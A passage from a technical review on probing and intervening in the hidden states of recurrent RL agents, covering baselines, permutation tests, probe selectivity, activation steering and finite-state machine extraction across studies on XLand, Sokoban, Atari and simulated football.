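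Wiles, Blair and Bodén take a middle position in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. They consider it well established that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of a finite machine as regions of their state space. But the networks can also learn languages that no finite machine can process, so whether a discrete description is right depends on the trained network. Kolen himself accepts that extraction is useful when the researcher is interested only in the extracted machine.

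Kolen's three-unit network also has hand-chosen weights and receives no input, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. An agent trained to remember the colour of a door for 50 steps may be less likely to have such dynamics, because tiny disturbances would soon swamp the memory. An analyst can test this by copying a hidden state, changing the copy slightly and feeding both the same recorded observations. If the two states move together again, discrete regions are at least plausible. The analyst could also apply the theoretical definition of a state almost directly, by replaying the same observations from several hidden states within one cluster and comparing the action probabilities over the next 50 steps.

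### Running the whole analysis on false data

A permutation test is valid only if it repeats every step that used the labels. For the XLand maps, this means recomputing the colours, the threshold and the choice of the best unit after each exchange of labels between episodes. The map itself can stay the same, since its fitting used no labels. If $k$ of $N$ shuffled analyses score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

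$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

Testing ten properties in each of three modules makes 30 tests, so one or two would pass at the 5% level by chance. Dividing the level by 30 corrects for this and gives a threshold of about 0.0017, which a shuffle test can reach only with at least 599 shuffles. If a label depends only on the goal, the shuffle should exchange labels between goals, so that episodes with the same goal still share a label.

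Changing the size of the map is another check. In the simple illustration with one independent label per episode, a meaningless property scores about 0.75 on a map with 900 units. With 100 units, each unit holds about 30 episodes and the score falls to 0.57. For a property that divides the hidden states into large regions, the score should fall much less. It also helps to refit the map from different random starting points, which tests whether the map is stable, and, if possible, to repeat the analysis on agents trained from different random seeds, which tests whether training tends to produce the same structure.

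None of these shuffles can test whether the hidden states form clusters at all. For that, the analyst needs artificial hidden states that drift in a similar way but have no clusters. One option is to fit a linear rule for the next hidden state,

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + b + \text{noise},$$

and use it to simulate 3,000 episodes from a single cloud of starting states, with bell-shaped noise. If a map or a t-SNE plot of these episodes has islands as clear as those in the real data, the islands are not evidence of discrete states. The reverse result is less conclusive. Harris found that a simple linear model of this type failed to capture all the slow trends in his simulated signals, so real hidden states could look more clustered than the artificial ones merely because they drift in a more complicated way.

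## What must a decoding score be compared with?

If a probe on an agent's hidden state predicts a task variable in new episodes far better than it predicts shuffled labels, the relationship is real, but it may not involve anything the agent learned or remembered. The variable may be visible in the current image or simply change with time. A network with random weights might carry it just as well, and a flexible probe might compute it from other information. Analysts can test each of these explanations by measuring how well a simpler system predicts the same variable.

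### The current observation

To find out whether memory matters, the analyst trains a second probe on the agent's observation at each step, using the same labels and test episodes. The observation must include every input to the network, such as the previous action and the agent's body readings. If the second probe scores as well as the first, memory explains none of the score.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for dozens of variables in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*. They trained simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of human footballers, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches for 80 billion time steps. Every 30 milliseconds, each player received its own joint angles and velocities, and the positions of the ball,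 the goalposts and the other players relative to its body. Several layers processed this input before it reached an LSTM.

Liu and colleagues labelled 500,000 time steps from 512 matches with yes-or-no features of the game. (The text gives 44 features, but the table of results lists 39.) They fitted three classifiers for each feature:

- a logistic regression on the observations from five consecutive time steps, which make velocities and very recent events available;
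- a logistic regression on the LSTM's state;
- a multi-layer perceptron, which is a non-linear probe, on the LSTM's state.

The table gives the balanced accuracies for some of the features.

| Feature | Linear, observations | Linear, LSTM state | Non-linear, LSTM state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Agent closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ball in the opponents' half | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
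| Shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The linear probe decoded 36 of the 39 features better from the LSTM's state than from the observations. For the other three (fallen teammates, fallen opponents and interceptions by a teammate), the difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network emphasises most features and de-emphasises a few, perhaps because a fallen teammate matters less to what the player does next.

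The results are weaker evidence about memory. Whether the agent is closest to the ball depends on a comparison of distances, which a linear probe cannot compute from coordinates. The ball's position is an even clearer case. According to the paper, the observations determine the exact positions of the ball, the goalposts and the edges of the pitch, so a suitable non-linear probe could work out which half the ball is in from a single observation. The LSTM's score of 0.80 is well below what such a probe could reach. It is higher than 0.63 because the network has converted its input into a form that suits a linear probe, which requires no memory. A non-linear probe on the observations would have tested memory more directly, but the three classifiers do not include one.

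The second and third classifiers measure how easily later layers could read a feature. The non-linear probe was significantly better than the linear one for 16 features, with the largest gain for dribbling. For the other 23, Liu and colleagues infer that the layers choosing the action have easy access to the information. This is plausible because the scores are close, although a non-significant difference does not show that they are equal. The data were split by time step rather than by match, so most test steps were within a fraction of a second of a training step from the same match. These near copies probably help the non-linear probe more than the linear one.

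The study's other analyses need the same baseline. The LSTM's states formed clearer clusters on a t-SNE plot than the raw observations did, but a useful rearrangement of the current input could also produce this. One coordinate of the LSTM's state separated standing players from fallen ones, which a linear probe on the observations could already do. Linear probes also predicted future events more accurately in stronger players. Stronger players may anticipate the game better, or their matches may be more predictable. A probe on the observations from the same matches could distinguish these explanations.

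Liu and colleagues tested what influences a player's actions by moving one object at random and measuring the change in the player's action probabilities. Moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate after about five hours of training, but less than five times the effect by the end of training. The test covered only the first step of a match, with the LSTM in a random starting state, so it measures reactions to the current observation and not the use of memory.

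### Removing the memory but keeping the network

A fairer comparison uses the trained network without its memory. The analyst resets the hidden state to zero, feeds in only the current observation and fits a probe to the resulting state. This state contains whatever the network computes from that observation, but nothing carried over from earlier steps.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used such states to test behaviour. Their agents had to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses without vision. At each step, an agent received the goal's position and its own position and heading, and it could discover walls only by bumping into them. The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes. The researchers rebuilt the hidden state at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$, the agents almost never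 succeeded, and performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000.

Fitting a probe for each value of $k$ would show how far back the decodable information comes from. A probe on a window of raw observations can serve a similar purpose, but its result is harder to interpret. The hidden state is computed from past inputs, so it cannot contain more information about the environment than the full history does. With enough flexibility and data, a probe on raw observations will therefore score at least as well as a probe on the hidden state once its window is long enough, and the informative result is the window length it needs.

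### An untrained network

The hidden state may contain information even from the distant past without any learning. The standard check is to feed the trained agent's recorded observations and actions to a network of the same design with random weights, then fit the same kind of probe to that network's hidden states. Using the same recordings matters because an untrained agent acting for itself would wander around and rarely encounter the situations of interest.

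A memory with a single unit shows why this baseline can score well:

$$m_t = 0.95\,m_{t-1} + x_t$$

The unit keeps 95% of its old value at each step and adds the new input $x_t$. If the input is always 1, the memory rises from 0 to 8.0 after 10 steps, 18.5 after 50 and 19.9 after 100. A cut-off at 18.5 perfectly separates the first half of a 100-step episode from the second. In a network with random weights, the constants in the network's own equations can supply this input, even if nothing in the environment indicates the time.

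The same unit can also retain information about an event. Suppose the first input is +1 for a red light and −1 for a blue one, and all later inputs are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the memory gives the right colour 99% of the time after 10 steps, 82% after 25 and 60% after 50. An analyst who tested the probe only shortly after the light would miss this decline and conclude that the network remembers the colour very well.

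Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, developed the general theory. Under certain conditions, the state of a recurrent network is an "echo" of its input history, in which older inputs matter less and less. One sufficient condition is that the same input always brings two different states closer together. In one example, Jaeger fed a sine wave to a network of 100 units with fixed random connections. He trained only the output weights, on 200 time steps, to produce half the seventh power of the wave. The mean squared error on test data was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. A linear readout can therefore be almost perfect even when the recurrent connections are untrained.

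### How much does training add?

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured the difference training makes. Their recurrent networks took no actions but learned to predict reward in a simulated mouse experiment, where an odour usually preceded a reward by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict the belief, which in this task is a list of 25 probabilities.

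| Networks with 50 units | Reward always follows | Reward missing in 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Untrained | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Each score is the share of variance that the probe explains on new data. The untrained networks reached about 60% of the trained networks' scores, so only the difference is evidence of learning. Untrained networks also scored higher when they had more units, because a larger random network gives the probe more traces of past inputs to combine. A fair baseline therefore needs as many units as the trained network. Its random weights also need a sensible scale, because the scale determines how long the network responds to an input.

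Hennig and colleagues found that the networks' dynamics distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. They started each network in its resting state, presented an odour or a reward, and counted the steps until the network settled again. The correct belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, because the reward may still be on its way. Every trained network showed the same difference, but the untrained networks did not, whatever their size. Networks could also do the task without a high probe score, since trained networks with only two units predicted reward accurately but encoded much less of the belief.

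Wijmans and colleagues trained a non-linear decoder to draw a floor plan from the final memory of their blind agents, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks that had followed the same paths. This is good evidence that training improves what the memory holds about the layout of a house.

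The result was less clear for agents with a depth camera:

| Depth-camera agents | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

The choice of score determines which network appears better. If 43% of the area were free floor, a decoder that labelled everything "free" would score 43% IoU for free floor and 50% balanced accuracy. The untrained network's results are close to both figures, so its decoder may have learned little more than to label everything "free". Wijmans and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

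They also placed the blind agents' final memories in second agents, which had to make the same journey again. The second agents' path efficiency was 85.0%, 22 percentage points above the first agents' 62.9%. The right baseline for the memory's contribution is a second agent that starts with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network. These agents were 13 points below those with a trained memory, so the other nine points must have a different cause. Part of the explanation is that the comparison left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed.

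An agent trained on a task that does not require the decoded variable is a stricter baseline than an untrained agent, because it has still learned something. Lin and colleagues decoded elapsed time equally well from agents trained to judge intervals, to remember a signal or to make a simple association. Decoding elapsed time from an agent therefore does not show that the agent learned to keep time.

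None of these comparisons shows that the agent ignores information a random network would also carry. For example, Deverett and colleagues' interval-timing agent could use an LSTM with random weights as its clock. If trained and untrained networks score equally, the analyst can conclude only that training did not make the information easier for this probe to read.

### The clock

Many variables become more or less common as an episode goes on. In XLand, for instance, an agent that satisfies its goal usually keeps satisfying it, so rewarding states become more common over time. This table shows an invented recording with 1,000 states from each third of an episode.

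| Part of the episode | Rewarding | Not rewarding | Prediction from time alone | Kept after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 50 | 950 | not rewarding | 50 of each |
| Middle third | 500 | 500 | not rewarding | 500 of each |
| Last third | 950 | 50 | rewarding | 50 of each |

The clock correctly classifies 950 of the 1,500 rewarding states and 1,450 of the 1,500 others, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. This would meet the criterion that Stooke and colleagues used for the XLand maps, even though the only information the rule could take from the hidden state is the time.

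The analyst can remove this advantage by matching, which means keeping equal numbers of rewarding and unrewarding states from each third and choosing at random from the larger group. Knowing which third a state comes from then gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so a higher score must come from something else. The analyst should also refit the probe on matched training data, because a probe fitted to the original recording may rely on time and miss a weaker signal of reward.

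Matching discards 1,800 of the 3,000 states in this example, and the early successes it keeps may come from unusually easy episodes. Thirds are also too coarse if reward becomes more common within each third. Narrower intervals solve this, and the narrowest option is to fit a probe at a single time step, as Lu and colleagues did in their lap-counting task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where the position in a chain of reasoning plays the role of the time step. The paper uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed, which happens more often for states from early positions. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states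 at the same position. On average, the area under the ROC curve was higher for the real labels than for the shuffled ones, by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis.

For a recurrent agent, exchanging labels between episodes, as in the permutation tests of the previous section, serves the same purpose as the second control. Unlike matching, it uses all the data, but it measures the clock's contribution without removing it.

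A related baseline from Wijmans and colleagues shows how accurate a decoder can be after such an exchange. They decoded where a blind agent had been 100 steps earlier, relative to its current position, with an average error of 1.0 metre. A decoder trained on hidden states from the wrong episodes had an average error of 3.2 metres. The gap shows that the first decoder uses episode-specific information, but some of this information is in the current input. If an episode is just over 100 steps old, the agent was near its starting point 100 steps ago, and its current position reading indicates where that starting point is.

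### What the probe adds

Flexible probes raise a different concern, because a large enough one can learn almost any rule from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure this with random labels that follow a fixed pattern. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's internal activity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* describes the procedure in two steps. The study (2025) gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, and then relabels the text so that each word has its assigned label wherever it occurs. The selectivity of a probe is

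$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

In the key-and-door task, an analyst could give each floor tile a random label and train a probe to predict the label of the agent's current tile. Suppose a linear probe predicts the real variable with 85% accuracy and the random labels with 60%, while a non-linear probe reaches 88% and 84%. The non-linear probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern for parts of speech, where linear probes were more selective than non-linear ones at similar accuracy.

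The method assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption, arguing that the representation itself may contain the information needed to predict them. One of the paper's probes reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

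This objection is especially serious for agents that track their position. If each of 60 tiles produces its own pattern in a hidden state of 256 numbers, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, even a linear probe can fit any labelling of the tiles. The probe's selectivity could then be close to zero simply because the agent's memory is very precise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random labels make an unnatural task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is to memorise the words and guess the most common label for new ones. Real task variables often depend on context too, since an agent can cross the same tile with or without the key. Success on the random labels thus indicates how well a probe memorises, but not how well it could compute the real variable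 from other facts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting AI systems, still describes selectivity as a remedy for overly powerful probes. It says that high selectivity means the representation genuinely encodes the property, and that low selectivity is inconclusive. The first claim is weaker, because a linear probe that predicts reward entirely from elapsed time could be highly selective against random tile labels even if the hidden state contained nothing specific to reward.

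Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to reach a score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits someone would need to send the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. In the online version, the probe predicts each new label before it learns from it, and the total cost is

$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t \mid h_t, \theta_{t-1}).$$

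Here $\theta_{t-1}$ denotes the probe's weights after training on the earlier examples. A confident correct prediction adds almost no bits, a 50/50 prediction adds 1 bit, and a confident mistake adds many.

Suppose two probes must each predict 1,000 labels, half of them true. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per label, and later reach 90% accuracy with well-calibrated confidence, at about 0.47 bits per label. The first gets there after 50 examples and needs about 496 bits in total, while the second takes 800 examples and needs about 894. Both would have the same accuracy score at the end. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes a variational version, which adds a measure of the probe's errors to a penalty for the complexity of its weights.

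Voita and Titov report that description length is more informative and stable than accuracy. *EigenNoise* (2022) adopts it partly because random representations sometimes match trained ones on accuracy. But description length also depends on the type of probe, and a label that is obvious from the current image will have a short description too. The analyst therefore still needs the observation and untrained-network baselines, measured in bits.

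With recordings of agents, the probe should also predict all the labels of an episode before it trains on any of them. Otherwise, if the states arrive in order, it can learn the phase from one state and repeat it for the near copies that follow, which makes the description misleadingly short.

### Does this unit track the phase of an episode?

Suppose one of the key-and-door agent's 256 network units separates "looking for the key" from "carrying it to the door" with a balanced accuracy of 90%. The scores in this table are invented.

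| Baseline | Doubt it addresses | Result for the claim "this unit tracks episode phase" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe on the current observation | the phase is visible now | 64% |
| Trained network with its memory reset | the network computes the phase from the current input | 66% for its best unit |
| Untrained network on the same recordings | any recurrent network would carry the phase | 76% for its best unit |
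| Time step alone | the phase merely follows the clock | 85% |
| States matched on time | the unit merely follows the clock | 83% for the trained unit, 58% for the best untrained one |
| Random labels or description length | the probe does the work | hardly needed, since a single cut-off cannot memorise much |

The trained unit is only five points better than the clock on the original recording, but it still scores 83% on the matched states, where a unit that tracked only time would fall to about 50%. Most of the untrained unit's apparent success came from tracking time. The analyst therefore learns more by applying the baselines together than by applying each one separately. The untrained network's score has to be that of its best unit, because the analyst also searched through 256 units to find the trained one.

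An average score of 83% could still come from a fading trace, with nearly perfect scores just after the agent picks up the key and poor ones near the door. Plotting the score against the number of steps since the pickup would show any such decline. The agent's position could also explain the score, which the analyst can check by comparing the same patch of floor before and after the pickup.

If the unit passes these tests too, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the unit records whether the agent has picked up the key. The pickup and the change of phase always happen together in this task, so separating them would require episodes in which the agent loses the key on the way and has to fetch it again. When the agent loses the key, a unit that tracks the phase should return to its earlier value, while one that records the first pickup should not change.

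## Does the agent use what the analysis finds?

Suppose that the network unit from the key-and-door task has passed every comparison. It changes when the agent picks up the key and keeps its new value all the way to the door. The agent may still ignore it. In the simplest design, a single layer turns the hidden state into action scores $Wh$, where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. Shifting the hidden state by an amount $\alpha$ along a direction $d$ changes the scores to

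$$W(h + \alpha d) = Wh + \alpha Wd$$

If $Wd$ is zero, shifting the hidden state along $d$ doesn't change the next action, even if a probe can accurately decode a variable from that direction. The shift could still affect later actions, because the network computes its next hidden state from the current one. To test whether the agent uses the variable, an analyst therefore has to change the hidden state and let the agent act for several steps.

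Information an agent doesn't use can enter its memory simply because the agent encounters it often. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with 64 recurrent units to find a target in a maze. A pink wall blocked a shortcut in some episodes and was absent in others. Early in training, agents that encountered the wall more often encoded it better in single units. Later, the encoding grew strongest in agents that had learned to use the wall to plan their routes, regardless of how often they encountered it. This suggests that the encoding is linked to planning, but a correlation across agents does not establish that any of them uses those units.

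A variable can also seem unused when the agent does use it. For example, the XLand agent might normally check its memory for whether it is holding an object. Erasing that information might still change nothing, because the agent's input supplies it again one step later.

### Four ways to intervene

Each of these tests changes the hidden state during an episode and compares what follows with an unedited run.

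| Test | Edit | If behaviour changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence a unit | hold one coordinate at a fixed value | the agent needs the unit, or the edit damaged the network | the unit is idle, or the same fact is available elsewhere |
| Erase a direction | remove all variation along a probe's weights | the agent needs something along that direction | the direction is idle, or the agent reads the variable from another one |
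| Write in another value | shift a "red door" state to where "blue door" states lie | if the agent turns to the blue door, it acts on that direction | the direction is idle, the shift was too small, or other parts of the memory contradict it |
| Replace with a prototype | substitute the cluster's prototype at every step | the agent needs detail that the clusters discard | the clusters keep enough for the task |

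One formula covers both erasing and writing in. For a probe with weights $w$, the smallest edit that gives the weighted sum $w \cdot h$ a chosen value $c$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{c - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Setting $c$ to the average over all states removes the variation along the direction, so the probe gives every state the same score. Setting it to the average over blue-door episodes instead makes the memory encode "blue" along that direction.

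The smallest edit can also change other variables. In an earlier example, the first unit's activity was a yes-or-no feature plus the agent's speed, the second unit's activity was the speed alone, and the best probe subtracted the second from the first. An agent moving at speed 2 without the feature has the state (2, 2). Using the formula to add the feature gives (2.5, 1.5), but an agent that really had the feature at this speed would have the state (3, 2). The edit has also lowered the encoded speed from 2 to 1.5, so a change in behaviour might have nothing to do with the feature. Shifting the state along the difference between the average states with and without the feature, here (1, 0), avoids this problem as long as the feature and the speed are unrelated.

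Edits to the hidden state are most misleading when they take it outside its normal range. The later layers then receive an input unlike anything in training, and the agent may fail regardless of what the edited variable represents. Setting a unit to zero or to its average often causes this problem. For example, a unit that is always near −1 or 1 can average 0 without ever taking that value. An analyst can check for the problem by measuring the distance from each edited state to the nearest recorded one, and by making random edits of the same size. If random edits do as much harm, the harm is not evidence that the agent uses the variable.

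Swapping in a hidden state from another episode avoids abnormal values, although the new state may not fit the agent's surroundings. It also changes everything that differs between the two episodes, so it tests the memory as a whole rather than a single variable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used such a swap in a language model that reasons in words. The donor state came from a point where the model was about to mention a different answer. After the swap, the model mentioned that answer next in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the analyst should likewise record both the next action and how the episode ends, because a swap may change the first without affecting the second.

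The same study also tried to steer the model by editing its internal state, but the editing method failed a check set in advance, so the study rightly drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

### Replacing the memory with a finite-state machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, carried out the replacement test on agents for six Atari games. Each agent had a gated recurrent unit with a hidden state of 32 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

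1. Record the trained agent's hidden states and the features it extracts from each image.
2. Train one network to turn each hidden state into a code, a list of numbers that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the hidden state from it. Train another to do the same for the image features.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that its memory passes through the code at every step.
4. If the score falls, train the combined network to match the original agent's action probabilities.
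5. Treat each distinct code as a state, record which state follows which, and merge states that lead to the same actions for every sequence of inputs.

The result is a finite-state machine. Because the agent has to play using the rebuilt memory, it should score lower if the code merges states with different futures. This partly answers Kolen's objection to such machines.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small tasks for which they knew the correct machine. The agent had to name a hidden mode that changed over time. One version required no memory, another only counting, and the third both counting and attention to the observations. They tested each version with four combinations of code lengths, and the method found the smallest correct machine in 11 of the 12 cases. In the remaining case, the machine had 50 states instead of 10 and was 98% accurate, so small errors in the code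 can greatly increase the number of states.

For the Atari games, the ranges in this table also cover four combinations of code lengths.

| Game | Original score | Score right after insertion | Score after further training | States | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
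| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Discrete states were enough to match or nearly match the agent's original score in four games. In Breakout, the agent has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The combined network did not press it and ran out of time, because the code reconstructed this rare situation poorly. A code can therefore reproduce nearly all of an agent's hidden states and still miss the few that most affect its score.

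These results do not imply that the original memory consisted of a few clusters. Even the shorter codes have 64 three-valued numbers, which allows about $3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, or roughly three bits for each of the 32 numbers in the hidden state. Passing the memory through such a code is more like rounding it than sorting it into phases. The small numbers in the last column come from the merging step, which compares states only by their future actions. Pong's three states, for example, correspond to its three actions.

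### Decisions that make no difference

Merging also makes the machines hard to interpret, according to Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that a single merged state could contain quite different game situations, so they kept the larger machines and looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. At each decision point, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirected the agent to the most common branch. They left a branch out if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance.

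The table gives one code size per task. The last three rows cover classic control problems with random elements, whereas the Atari games were deterministic.

| Task | Decision points, before and after | States, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5, 0 | 630, 546 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 0, 0 | 1,097, 1,097 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 5, 0 | 1,659, 1,598 | 404, 404 |
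| Ms. Pac-Man | 34, 0 | 895, 776 | 3,060, 3,080 |
| Pong | 2, 0 | 384, 271 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 18, 0 | 2,244, 1,834 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35, 0 | 1,914, 1,832 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 9, 2 | 12, 4 | −77.1, −80.7 |
| CartPole | 6, 2 | 7, 4 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249, 230 | 1,389, 1,321 | 204.9, 197.3 |

Every Atari machine could play equally well without responding to the screen. In Pong, for example, the agent entered one of several loops of states at the start of each round. Danesh and colleagues traced the choice of loop to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A probe could presumably have decoded from the agent's memory whether the round was odd, and this variable did affect which states came next. But forcing the agent into the same loop every time did not reduce its reward. A variable can therefore influence an agent's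 behaviour without contributing to its reward, so researchers should specify which of the two a test measures.

The two studies also describe Pong in opposite ways. Koul and colleagues' merged machine needs no memory because the current observation alone determines the action, while Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine needs no observations because the action depends only on the position in a fixed sequence. Both score the maximum of 21. This is possible because the game is deterministic and the agent repeats the same winning shot, so each frame tends to occur at one point in the routine, and either the frame or the position is enough to determine the action. A successful replacement shows that the information it retains is sufficient, but not that the original agent relied on it.

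The same repetition limits how far the Atari results generalise. A machine with over a thousand states and no decision points is close to a recording of one game. In preliminary experiments with random versions of the Atari games, the sequences from different episodes shared few states, and the machines were hard to analyse. Lunar Lander, where pruning removed fewer than a tenth of the decision points, is a better guide to agents such as XLand's, which meet new situations in every episode.

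### Writing plans into a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence that a recurrent agent uses a decoded variable comes from Sokoban. The linear probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the cell state also supply directions for writing in a different plan. To make the agent represent a square as "push the box left from here", for example, they added the weights for that answer to the 32 numbers at the square:

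$$g' = g + w_k$$

They designed levels in which the agent or a box could reach the same place by a short route or a longer one. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit added the "never" direction to squares on the short route at every step. It also added the direction for the first move on the long route until the agent or the box had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so merely confusing the agent was not enough. The comparison edits used random vectors of similar length.

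| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. In layer 3, the five random probes for the agent's route averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since no success rate can fall below zero, at least one of them must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes drive the agent onto the only alternative. The layer 3 result for the box's route is therefore more convincing than the one for the agent's route, although its success rate is lower. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the effective sample is smaller than 200.

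*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* ran the test on difficult levels that the researchers had not built for it. Its edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen answer to a fixed strength, and sets the scores for the other answers to zero. The simpler addition that Bush and colleagues used had too little effect on these levels. The study measured how often the agent's action changed as intended. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any available alternative worked.

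| Variable | Probe's F1 score | Action changed as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect. The probes for the next box and the agent's direction had similar F1 scores, not far below the score for box directions, but editing along them rarely changed anything.

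A weak effect does not prove that the agent doesn't use the variable. The study changed only the square that a box, the target or the agent occupied at the time, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan, and the agent sometimes malfunctioned. It acted randomly when an edit was too strong and did not respond when an edit was too weak. The agent also resisted edits that would have pushed a box into a position it could not be recovered from, which is why the box probe does so much better in the best case.

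Later work on the same network supports a more cautious reading of the probe-based test, because the network clearly uses the agent's planned direction more than that test had suggested. Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels they had labelled by hand instead of shifting the network's activations along a probe's weights. In 10,000 recorded steps, edits to the channels for the agent's movement produced an alternative action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. They point out that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their score includes the steps when it is. The gap between the two scores is approximate, since the experiments may not have used equally difficult levels.

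### Silencing units

Taufeeque and colleagues also used silencing in a Sokoban agent, to compare the 59 channels that carry planned paths with the other 37. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the observation and the other channels. This removes what the channel has stored over time but lets it respond to the current board, so its activity stays closer to normal than it would if held at zero.

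Silencing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and silencing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. That comparison favours the path channels because there are more of them, but silencing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, about four times the drop from silencing the 37 others. The labels therefore identify channels that the agent needs, though the 10.5% drop means that the other channels also contribute somewhat.

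Selective units do not always matter more than other units. Disabling time cells or ramping cells harmed the performance of Lin and colleagues' agents about as much as disabling random units. To show that an agent depends on a selective unit, an analyst therefore needs to compare the effect of silencing it with the effect of silencing other units that have similar average activity and variation. Silencing the selective unit should do more damage, particularly in the situations that the unit distinguishes. For example, if a unit tracks whether the agent has the key, silencing it should cause mistakes after the agent picks up the key but not before.

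### Memories that undo an edit

A single edit can also fail because the memory recovers from it. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes and several video games. The agents kept their memory across many episodes of the same task. Their hidden states settled into a closed loop and soon returned to it after a disturbance to either the memory or the environment.

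To measure this, the researchers ran two copies of an agent and its environment from almost the same starting point and tracked the distance $\delta$ between them. Over $K$ steps, the average rate of change is approximately

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_t}$$

A negative value means that the copies converge again. Over 1,000 steps, the values were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for randomly initialised networks. This is evidence against the kind of instability Kolen described, at least for small disturbances in agents that had already settled into a routine.

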